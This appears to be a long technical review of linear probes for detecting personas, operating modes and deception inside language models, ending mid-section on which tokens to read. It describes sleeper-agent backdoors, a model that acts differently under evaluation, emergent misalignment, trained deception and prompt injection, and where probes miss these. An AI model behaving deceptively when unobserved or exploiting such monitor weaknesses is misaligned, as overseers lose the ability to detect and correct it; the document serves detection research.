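# Using linear probes to separate personas and operating modes inside language models

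## What a mode probe measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers to find out what information they carry. Researchers can use probes to study the different states in which a single large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write. The same model can answer as a helpful assistant, as a pirate the user has asked it to play, or in a manner that appears only under special conditions, such as a safety test. A probe that told these states apart could warn of a change before it appears in the text. It is unclear whether existing probes do this, because a high score could reflect several different things.

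### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unhelpful" might be split into "un" and "helpful". The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Each run passes through a series of layers, several dozen in a large model. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand numbers long, called the token's activation at that layer.

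*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the parts of a model as sharing one channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads a token's current vector, computes an update and adds it to that vector. The activation after layer 20 is therefore the token's starting vector plus twenty layers of updates. Part of each update comes from attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the word "pirate" in an instruction can affect the activations of a reply hundreds of tokens later.

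A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation *h* by a weight and adds up the products, usually with a constant: score = *w*·*h* + *b*. With activation (2, −1, 0.5), weights (1, 0, 2) and no constant, the score is 3. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. To find the weights, researchers need a contrast set, such as replies in the voice of a pirate and replies in the voice of the ordinary assistant. They can fit the weights to predict from an activation which voice the reply is in, or they can use the difference of means, which is the average pirate activation minus the average assistant activation.

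The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose a probe for a pirate persona scores ten pirate replies and ten assistant replies, which make a hundred pirate-assistant pairs. If the pirate reply scores higher in 90 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on ranking, so a probe can have a perfect AUROC on each of two datasets and still need a different threshold for flagging replies in each.

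Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. To continue a villain's speech or a forum quarrel well, it has to learn how villains and quarrelsome people write. In post-training, developers train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, and reinforce the replies they prefer.

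### Personas and operating modes

A persona is the character the model writes as, including its traits and identity. An operating mode is any internal state that shapes behaviour across many prompts. Every persona is an operating mode, but a model can change its mode while keeping the same persona.

The most familiar mode is the default assistant, the helpful AI character that a model plays unless the prompt specifies another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) locate this character within a space of several hundred others and find that some conversations move a model away from it.

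When a model plays a character, that character replaces its default persona. Developers often assign the character in a system prompt, the instructions they place before a conversation, such as "You are a pirate." The model's name, style and professed opinions change together and stay changed whatever the next question is about. The replacement can also be partial. Among the role-played replies that Lu and colleagues collected, some dropped every mention of being an AI, while others kept that identity and borrowed only a few attributes of the role.

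Some behaviour appears only under a trigger or a test. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally when, for example, the prompt gives the year as 2023, but follows a hidden harmful policy when the year is 2024. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a milder case, in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it writes Python code with type hints (optional notes on what kind of value a variable holds) only during evaluations. Afterwards, the model added type hints when the prompt announced an evaluation or gave enough clues to infer one. The same assistant can write both kinds of code, so this set-up doesn't require a second character. A probe that separated the two conditions would detect a change of mode without a change of persona.

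Training can shift a model's mode more permanently. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow bad examples begins to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple coding requests, and the models then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. The training examples contained no such statements, so training must have changed something broader than a coding habit.

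### A character or a kind of text

One account of that broader change is that a model infers who is writing and continues as that writer would. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, compares a model trained on prediction to a law of physics, and the characters in its output to objects that move under that law. In this comparison, the model is separate from its characters, so it can produce an agent with one goal and, after a change of prompt, an agent with the opposite goal, without having either goal itself.

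*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that those representations then influence what the model writes. Andreas illustrates both claims with a toy encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and a third type believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas sampled 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them without any information about the authors. A linear classifier on the network's internal state at the fifth token recovered the author's type in held-out articles with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for type A articles, the network wrote type A propositions 89% of the time. These authors are only lists of beliefs,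 much simpler than personas, but mode probes follow the same procedure of reading the internal state, then setting it and observing the output.

Marks and colleagues extend the idea to chat assistants. According to their Persona Selection Model, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. This fits well with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code starts to misbehave broadly. Someone who adds vulnerabilities to code without being asked is probably not a decent and competent helper, so the training examples are evidence for a worse character. When the prompts in the training data explicitly request insecure code, the code no longer suggests malice, and the broad misbehaviour does not appear.

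Activations offer some support too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) compared models before and after such training using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. One component, which they named the toxic persona feature, controlled the misalignment most strongly. Marks and colleagues note that it is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in OLMo-3-7B that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. The directions formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still be used to steer the finished chat model, which suggests that at least some of what the model uses to represent characters forms before it is trained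 as an assistant.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsettled how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a neutral simulation engine and every goal belongs to a character. At the other, the network has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, a simple mechanism selects among characters to serve an aim that no single character has, such as keeping users engaged. A set of persona directions could miss a mode that belongs to this mechanism. Marks and colleagues also warn of a streetlight effect. Representations that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates, which would bias the available evidence towards explanations based on characters.

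A probe may detect only what kind of text is in the context. Pirate replies contain pirate words, so a direction can separate them from other replies even if the model represents no pirate character. One check that takes little compute is to train a classifier on the text alone. The common choice is TF-IDF with logistic regression, which counts words, gives more weight to rarer ones and predicts the label from the result. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of model-internal information only to the extent that it beats the strongest text-only baseline.

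Some probes do poorly by that rule. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares activation probes with a text classifier on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. For Gemma-3-12B, the text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.97 on factual items and 0.91 on opinions, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 0.88 and 0.84, and trailed the probe by 0.03 to 0.08. The activation probes may still have detected something deeper than wording, but their accuracy alone gives little reason to think so.

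*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a wider margin between activation probes and a text classifier, in models that must decide whether to intervene or abstain. The probes beat the classifier modestly before the model reasoned in writing and substantially afterward. They seem to detect a state that forms as the model works. But the classifier had only the input text, and the written reasoning may have stated the decision, so a fairer comparison would give the classifier the reasoning as well.

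*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a finding that is harder to explain with word counts. Gilg and colleagues (2026) identified a direction that encodes how much a model likes a given task. Under the default assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but under an evil persona it is strongly active for phishing. A classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word cannot reverse its ranking of two tasks when the persona changes, so the activations must somehow combine task and character.

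The two views overlap. Inferring an author is one way of registering what kind of text is in the context, so a deflationist can accept the first of Andreas's claims almost unchanged. The two views differ on whether the inferred state carries over to new material and governs what the model writes. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) build probes on the character view in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, but they leave open whether the clusters they find are distinct persona states or artefacts of how they constructed their axes.

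### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

Researchers use probes to support claims of quite different strength:

1. Separation: the two classes differ along the direction.
2. Transfer: the difference survives changes of wording and data.
3. Tracking: the score follows the model's behaviour.
4. Control: changing the activations along the direction changes the behaviour.

The standard a probe must meet depends on the study's purpose. A monitor that flags suspicious prompts for human review doesn't need evidence of control, but a claim that a model has slipped out of its assistant persona does need evidence of tracking. A probe can also meet a higher standard and fail a lower one. For example, a direction may push a model towards pirate speech but still detect it poorly.

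Showing that a probe separates modes requires testing it on examples not used to fit it and comparing it with baselines. Besides the text classifier, Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, which involves assigning random labels to the inputs, fitting the same kind of probe and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real one. The difference, called selectivity, is the part of the real probe's accuracy that its flexibility does not explain. Even a clean result reveals little about how a model works, because almost any smooth property becomes linearly readable given enough features. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulation and with image models. In the simulation, a linear readout recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from a network with random, untrained weights and about 100 hidden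 units, matching the result from a trained network.

To show transfer, researchers fit the probe on one collection and test it on another that shares the mode and as little else as possible. A pirate direction fitted on questions about food should also work on questions about law, and on a pirate who avoids nautical slang. This test is harder, but passing it is not decisive. Kutluozen and colleagues found that random networks did worse than trained ones on data outside the fitting range at small and moderate widths, but came close to them at large widths.

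The sleeper agent experiment shows how transfer can mislead. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), as recounted by Barez and colleagues, built a detector from simple pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the resulting direction identified triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid's group suggested that this happened because triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them. The detector's success is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents danger.

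Testing whether a probe tracks the model's mode requires labels for what the model did, rather than what it was told to do. Suppose a pirate prompt produces 70 replies in character and 30 plain assistant answers. A probe that detects the instruction gives all 100 about the same score, while a probe that detects the mode should separate the 70 from the 30. Its score should also change during a conversation when the model's behaviour changes.

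Information can remain in a model's activations after the model has used it, which complicates interpreting a mode score. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models evaluate nested true-or-false expressions step by step. At each point, they measured how well separated the activations for "true" and "false" were, using a geometric quantity that requires no trained classifier. The separation peaked just before the model wrote the result of a step, fell, and rose again when a later step needed that result. Ordinary probes stayed accurate long after the computation. By analogy, a high mode score late in a conversation may be a trace of an earlier state. The meaning of a direction can also change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information on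 the factual side of a direction at the start of a conversation can be on the non-factual side by the end. A probe that passes its checks on opening turns may therefore fail on later ones.

Testing whether a direction controls a mode requires intervening on the model's activations. In steering, researchers add a multiple of the direction, *h* + *αv*, while the model writes and look for a shift towards the mode. In ablation, they subtract the component along the direction, *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²)*w*, and look for the mode to weaken. They can also transplant that component from a pirate reply into an assistant reply and check whether the assistant reply takes on the pirate's voice. These tests need comparison directions of equal size, because a large enough push in almost any direction can disturb the output. A null result from ablation is hard to interpret because the model may hold a redundant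 copy of the information elsewhere.

Probe accuracy is a poor guide to how intervening on the probed information will affect a model's behaviour. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed information that probes had identified and measured the effect on behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises their result as showing that information can be probed well without being important to the task. The 2026 paper starts with a direction that does change behaviour and examines whether the components most closely aligned with it are the ones that carry its effect.

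## Writing the contrast set

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of training examples, even if researchers meant it to learn something else. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying and deception, which differ mainly in their training examples. One learned from statements about cities and from Spanish translations, another from role-play scenarios, and a third from truthful and dishonest replies to the same conversation. Some are called deception probes, although their examples teach them to detect lies. That is a narrower task, since a speaker can also deceive by leaving something out.

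An ideal contrast set would contain pairs that differ in the model's mode and in nothing else. But a model computes its activations from the text in front of it, so two examples with identical text have identical activations. Something in the text has to differ, either in the prompt that puts the model into a mode or in the reply that the mode produces. Researchers can only choose which difference to accept. Five common choices are:

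| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | What can leak into the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed trait instructions | The system prompt and the reply | The questions | The instruction; the wording, topics, length and format of the reply |
| Contrastive teacher forcing | The system prompt | The question and every token of the reply | The instruction and its length; how well the reply suits the speaker |
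| Role-tag pairs | The role attached to a text (system, user, assistant or tool) | The text | The role markers; the position of the message |
| Test or real use | A phrase that announces a test or a real user | The rest of the prompt | The words of the announcement; who the other party is |
| Yes or no answers | One word | The question | The words "yes" and "no" |

### Opposed instructions and shared questions

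The most direct method is to tell the model to show a trait, tell it to show the opposite trait, and ask it the same questions both times. The best-known version is the persona vectors pipeline, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, outlines how it works, and Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, give the counts:

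1. The researchers write the name of a trait and a short description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery".
2. A strong language model turns the description into five pairs of opposed system prompts, forty questions and a scoring rubric.
3. The researchers set half the questions aside for evaluation. For the other twenty, the model under study writes ten replies to each combination of system prompt and question, which makes 5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000 replies on each side.
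4. Another model, the judge, scores how strongly each reply shows the trait. The researchers drop replies whose score doesn't match the system prompt.
5. They average the activations over the tokens of each reply, then over all the replies on each side, and subtract one average from the other.

The result is one persona vector per layer, and Chen and colleagues kept the one that steered the model most strongly.

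Suppose the contrast is between a reckless adviser and a cautious adviser. One system prompt tells the model to urge people towards big gambles, and the other tells it to help people protect what they have. A user asks, "I have inherited £20,000. What should I do with it?" The reckless adviser replies, "Put all of it into one small biotech company and don't look back!" The cautious adviser replies, "Clear any debts, keep six months of expenses in savings, and consider a diversified fund for the rest."

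The two replies answer the same question, but one is a short, excited reply about biotech and the other is a longer sequence of steps about debts and savings. Averaging over many questions removes details specific to a single question, such as biotech, but not features that accompany recklessness on most questions, such as exclamation marks and short sentences. The direction will contain these features, along with whatever the model uses to represent a reckless speaker.

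Kocielnik and colleagues ran a smaller version of the pipeline on a very similar contrast. They described one persona as "risk-seeking and bold" and the other as "cautious and risk-averse", and inserted each description into five fixed templates. Each model answered twelve questions once per template, giving 60 replies per persona. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B about a free afternoon, the bold persona described skateboard tricks and the cautious one chose to read something from a reputable source. The questions came from a set written to probe the Big Five personality traits, and three were about planning, deadlines or keeping track of tasks. On these, the bold persona sounded spontaneous and the cautious one organised, so the replies differed in conscientiousness as well as in appetite for risk.

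This leak did not carry over into the direction in the obvious way. When the researchers steered models towards the bold side, the models rated themselves higher on conscientiousness and on every other Big Five trait. Reading the replies is a good way to find possible confounds, but it doesn't show which of them the direction contains.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether persona vectors predict behaviour. They took the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and projected it onto the vector. Lambert reports that this score predicts how strongly the model will express the trait in its reply, so a developer could flag a change of persona before the user sees any text. This result is the main reason to think of persona vectors as monitors. However, by that token the model has also read any instruction to show the trait. If the prompts vary in how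 strongly they ask for flattery, a score that measured only the strength of the request would also predict the replies. A stricter test would keep the system prompt the same, vary the user's question, and check whether the score is higher for questions that lead to more flattery.

### One reply read behind two descriptions

Contrastive teacher forcing removes the differences between replies. In teacher forcing, researchers record a model's activations while it reads a finished text instead of writing its own. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) applies the contrastive method to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model first answers a question under a neutral system prompt, which asks for a direct and concise answer and describes no speaker. It then reads its own answer twice, once after a description of "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful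 guidance" and once after a description of a careful and helpful writer. Nadaf averages the activations over the answer's tokens for each reading, subtracts one average from the other, and checks with a program that the two token sequences match exactly.

For the inheritance question, the neutral answer might be, "Pay off expensive debts, then consider a low-cost index fund." Using this same answer in both readings removes the biotech company, the exclamation mark and the difference in length. If the activations at the word "fund" still differ between the two readings, the cause must come before the answer.

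The difference between the two sides in the persona vectors pipeline is roughly the sum of contributions from the persona, the instruction and the reply. Teacher forcing removes the reply's contribution but leaves the other two mixed together. The system prompts still contain different words and can differ in length, which shifts the answer to a different position in the context. Nadaf matched the descriptions for length and recorded the gap that remained.

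A subtler difference between the prompts is how well the same answer suits each speaker. Advice to pay off debts is less expected from a reckless adviser than from a cautious one, so the direction could partly measure how unexpected the answer is. Generating the answer under a neutral prompt doesn't solve this, because an ordinary assistant's financial advice is already cautious. Researchers could check by repeating the procedure with a reckless answer as the fixed text. The direction should flip if it measures unexpectedness, but stay much the same if it measures the speaker.

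Nadaf points out that a model can be told different things without behaving differently. The model wrote the answer before it saw either description, so these pairs cannot show that it would act on the descriptions. Nadaf relies on interventions for that evidence.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a related design from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in which the fixed text is a factual statement the model did not write. The model reads "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The label records only which instruction the model received. The researchers ignore the last five tokens, so the probe covers roughly "The blue whale is the" and cannot use whether the full statement is true.

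### Message roles, tests and one-word answers

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing whether each message comes from the system prompt, the user, the assistant or a tool such as a search engine. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, use probes fitted to these roles. To build a contrast set for such a probe, researchers can place the same web page under each role in turn. The wording is then identical across roles, so the probe cannot rely on users writing more casually than assistants do.

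High accuracy on such pairs is unimpressive because the probe can still rely on the markers. Text whose marker disagrees with its apparent speaker provides a better test. Prompt injection produces such text. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email, hoping the model will obey it as if it came from someone with authority. Gupta and Tembey describe an experiment in which Ye and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 injection attempts and measured how much the model's activations on the injected text resembled those on user messages. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest resemblance and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The marker is unlikely to explain this rise, because the injected text came through a channel for outside data.

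Role-tag pairs identify which speaker a text belongs to. They would not help distinguish the reckless adviser from the cautious one, because both write as the assistant.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) contrasts tests with real use by reusing 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues, who trained the model that adds type hints during evaluations. One prompt in each pair contains "You are talking to a real user:" and the other contains "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The pairs are short and well matched, but the user is presumably human and the evaluator is an AI, so a direction that encodes whether the model is talking to a human would also separate the prompts perfectly. Adding prompts with human evaluators and AI users would remove this confound.

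The simplest pairs differ only in a yes or no answer, like those used to build the sleeper agent detector. They never put the model into the mode of interest, and the probe may learn the difference between the words "yes" and "no". Researchers can reduce that risk by reversing half the questions, so that "yes" belongs to the dangerous class after "Are you doing something dangerous?" and to the safe class after "Are you acting safely?"

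### How many prompts, and how varied

Most persona studies use about as many instructions and questions as Chen and colleagues did. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five instructions on each side and 20 questions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues study models that have had no assistant training. They combine each of 20 prompts with five ways of inducing a persona and sample ten replies of up to 64 tokens from each combination. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses eight instructions and 15 questions, and keeps about 200 replies per side.

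A thousand replies make a less varied sample if they come from only five instructions. If all five reckless prompts contain the word "bold", so does the context of every reckless reply, and adding more questions will not change that. Natarajan and colleagues provide some evidence that instructions matter more than the rest of the set. They fitted 2,000 probes to Gemma-2-9B, varying the system prompts, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. The system prompts explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the system prompts explained 71.0%.

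Those prompts differed in meaning as well as wording, though. Some asked for white lies, others for concealment or forgery, and probes for different kinds of deception should perform differently. *PERSONA* (2026) comes closer to isolating the wording by having several language models write the opposed prompts for the same traits. The resulting vectors steered Llama-3-8B well whichever model wrote the prompts, including small open models. So the exact phrasing may matter little as long as the prompts ask for the right behavior and vary enough.

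Too little variety can also make a direction look more general than it is. In an early version of the experiment, Nadaf built writing-style directions for medicine, finance, sport and code from a single formal-versus-casual pair. The four directions came out almost identical, partly because the prompts were identical. Before comparing style with persona, Nadaf replaced the pair with 12 different style contrasts, to match the 12 pairs of reckless and cautious descriptions.

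Varied prompts still need to match within each pair, apart from the trait being contrasted. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives example pairs for several traits. In the formality pair, the formal prompt is a request for a professional email summarising quarterly performance, and the informal one is a request for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. These differ in formality, but also in medium, audience and probably length. Asking for the same email to the same colleague in two registers would leave fewer differences.

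The direction also depends on what the persona is compared with. Subtracting the cautious adviser from the reckless one gives (reckless − default) + (default − cautious), which mixes two departures from the default assistant. For a monitor meant to detect when a model leaves its default persona, the default is the more natural comparison. Lu and colleagues map 275 roles, with 1,200 replies for each role and another 1,200 for the default. The default replies answer the same questions, with either no system prompt or one of four bland ones, such as "Respond as yourself". The bland prompts reduce the chance that the direction encodes only the presence of a system prompt.

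A direction may also fail to distinguish the model's traits from the user's. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* builds separate vectors for a model told to show a trait and for a model replying to a user who shows it. In the adviser example, the second case would be a cautious assistant talking to a reckless investor. A probe that fires on this conversation has detected recklessness in the context, not in the assistant.

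### Filtering, held-out questions and the source of the text

Models do not always adopt the persona they are given. In the experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, OLMo-3-7B began its answers about a free afternoon under both descriptions by stating that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. The researchers had left out the judge, so these replies stayed in the averages. If 30% of the reckless replies come from the default assistant persona, the reckless average moves about 30% of the way towards the default, and the direction becomes shorter and noisier.

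Most studies therefore filter replies. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, *Persona Matters* and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* all use a cut-off of 50 out of 100 for both the strength of the trait and the coherence of the reply. Lu and colleagues also sort replies by whether the model plays the role fully or somewhat, and compute a separate vector for each group with at least ten replies.

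Judge models mislabel some replies. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, labelled 120 replies by hand and agreed with the judge model on 85% of them for fabrication and 82% for omission. Some disagreements followed a pattern, such as the judge marking a reply as an omission because it left out details the user hadn't asked about. A probe fitted to such labels may learn the judge's recurring errors. Filtering also selects on text, because text is the judge's only input. The replies that remain are those in which recklessness is most obvious from the words, so a word-counting classifier will separate them more easily than the unfiltered replies. Researchers should compare the probe with a text classifier on the filtered set, since the probe was trained on that set.

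Testing on held-out questions helps catch a probe that has memorised the topics in the contrast set. Chen and colleagues reserve twenty of their forty questions, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues evaluate on 20 neutral prompts that contain no persona. Splitting the replies at random would be a much weaker check, because with ten replies per prompt, nearly every question and instruction would appear in both the training and test sets. A careful study would also hold out some of the system prompts, since a probe could memorise the instructions too. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* uses 50 held-out prompts, some of which change the topic or the genre.

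Researchers also have to decide who writes the replies. Text written by the model under study is on-policy, and text from any other source is off-policy. Off-policy text is easy to get and to match, and it can include behaviour that the model rarely shows. But the model may process another writer's text differently from its own, and a monitor will mostly run on the model's own text. The blue whale statements are off-policy. The persona vectors pipeline is on-policy, because the model writes the replies for each persona while in that persona. Nadaf's design is between the two, because the model wrote the answer but was in neither persona when it did.

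### The instruction leak

The system prompt usually remains in the context while researchers record activations, so a probe may detect the instruction to be reckless whether or not the model follows it. This problem, the instruction leak, affects both opposed instructions and teacher forcing.

Judge filtering makes the leak harder to notice. Suppose the model follows the reckless instruction in 800 of 1,000 replies and ignores it in the other 200. Filtering removes those 200. In every remaining example, whether reckless or cautious, the reply matches the instruction, so the filtered set can't be used to tell which of the two the probe has learned to detect.

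Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game in which a model knows a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should report the value truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted to one is also fitted to the other. With rivals they are always opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it deceived every rival in the evaluation. A probe for the true value, fitted only on conversations with allies, then had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000. The mixed set was about twice as large, which may account for some of the gain, but the comparison shows that the model had not lost the true value.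 The ally-only probe had followed something closer to the answer the game calls for.

Research on prompt injection separates an instruction from its effect more directly, because many attacks fail. Gupta and Tembey tested a probe trained to tell clean prompts from prompts with an injected instruction, and it detected the instruction better when the model did not follow it. On a Qwen model, the probe distinguished failed attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.898, but successful attacks with an AUROC of only 0.637. On a Gemma model, the figures were 0.980 and 0.821. A persona probe with the same fault would give its highest scores when the model was given the reckless prompt but did not adopt the persona.

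Some validation tests cannot reveal the leak. *Neural Transparency* (2025) checks persona scores against system prompts written to express a trait at five levels, and finds that the scores rise with the level for most traits, though only weakly for hallucination. This shows that the scores follow the instruction, but testing whether they also follow the model's behaviour requires scoring the replies.

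Natarajan and colleagues take a more favourable view of instruction pairs. They argue that the large effect of the system prompt shows that the probes detect an intent to deceive, and that the factual content matters little. But a probe that responds only to the instruction would also depend heavily on the system prompt and hardly at all on the facts. One of their examples fits either explanation. A system prompt made the model a spokesperson for Boeing and told it to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. The model answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, and the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe flags honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A simpler explanation is that it detected a prompt that encouraged deception.

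There are several ways to reduce the leak:

- Keep the replies that fail the filter and use them as a test, since they should score like the default assistant.
- Include prompts that mention the persona without assigning it, such as "Describe how a reckless adviser would answer, then give your own advice", and score only the advice.
- Delete the system prompt after the model has written its reply, and record activations as the model reads the reply behind a neutral prompt.

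Deleting the system prompt is the reverse of contrastive teacher forcing, because the prompt stays the same and the reply varies. One of the older lie detectors in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* similarly uses truthful and dishonest replies to the same system and user messages. With the system prompt deleted, a probe can't detect the instruction itself, but it may separate the replies by their wording. The two methods have opposite weaknesses, so they work well together. If a direction from teacher-forced pairs also separates the reread replies, neither the instruction nor the wording of the replies can easily explain both results. The direction could still represent talk about risk, which appears in both the instructions and the replies.

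Another option is to build the contrast set without instructions. Kocielnik and colleagues had models play a card game in which each extra card brings a possible gain and a risk of loss. They sorted game positions by how many cards the model itself was inclined to turn over, and used the two ends as the contrast. They also built directions from instructions such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", which ask for risk and for large numbers at the same time. To test how much this mattered, they removed twelve directions that represented such shortcuts. The directions based on the model's own decisions depended less on the shortcuts, keeping 74% of their effect on the model's choices, compared with 32% for the instruction-based ones. However, they kept only 7% of their effect on a different gambling task.

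### Prompted and unprompted modes

Even a probe that detects when a model follows an instruction may miss the same behaviour when it arises without one. A model told to give reckless advice can treat recklessness as part of the task, and it may represent the request, the role and its own compliance together. The request is absent if the model became reckless through training or during a conversation.

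Instructed and spontaneous deception may also become detectable at different times. Luikham compared deception that a system prompt demanded from Llama-3.1-70B with deception it produced when a scenario only gave it a reason to deceive. On the spontaneous examples, a probe trained on examples of the same kind reached an AUROC of only 0.60 at the last token of the prompt, but 0.98 on the tokens of the reply. Most of the detectable difference there seems to appear as the model writes, whereas an instruction to deceive is already in the context before the reply begins.

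The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception only partly overlap. Luikham measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Over the tokens of the reply, it was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, far above the 0.01 expected by chance. At the last token of the prompt, it was only 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. A probe trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty recognised 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

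*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an even larger gap. Its detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 at separating prompted deception from truthful replies, where 0.5 is guessing. On spontaneous deception, the on-policy detectors scored 0.61 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.72 for a 70-billion-parameter one, while the off-policy detectors scored 0.54 and 0.53. At the threshold chosen for use, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The authors do not take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. That is fair, but it doesn't make the detector more useful, since a human reader would also miss subtle lies.

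Some evidence points the other way. *Personality Vector* (2025) compares a model instructed to have a personality with one trained to have it, and finds cosine similarities above 0.90 at every layer. However, both models were answering the same questionnaire, so their activations would have been similar whatever their personalities. Comparing how each model's activations changed from the original model's would be more informative. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) finds similarities of 0.83 to 0.92 between a persona set by a system prompt and the same persona set by examples of its replies. This suggests that an explicit instruction isn't essential, although both methods put the persona into the context. When the researchers induced the persona by steering, which adds nothing to the context, the similarity was only 0.11 to 0.20.

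Unprompted examples are therefore worth collecting, at least for testing, though they are scarce. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive test replies were spontaneous. Spontaneous examples may also make better training data. In Luikham's experiments, probes fitted on spontaneous deception reached an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best probe fitted on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception produces a weaker signal, so a probe that can detect it easily detects the instructed kind. The labels on the spontaneous examples may also have helped, because a judge assigned them after reading each reply, whereas the instructed examples took their labels from the prompt.

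## Recording activations and fitting the direction

Once researchers have a contrast set, they run the model on every example and save its activations. A 200-token reply in a 32-layer model produces 6,400 activations, one per token at each layer, but most probes use only one activation or one average per reply. Researchers therefore have to choose which tokens and layer to use before they fit a direction.

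### Which tokens to read

An activation can reflect only the text up to and including its own token, so a probe's score at the last prompt token is a prediction about the reply. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions by giving models contradictory instructions. For example, the system prompt could ask for a reply in the JSON data format while the user asked for plain prose. A program checked which instruction the reply followed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe at the last prompt token predicted the outcome with 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

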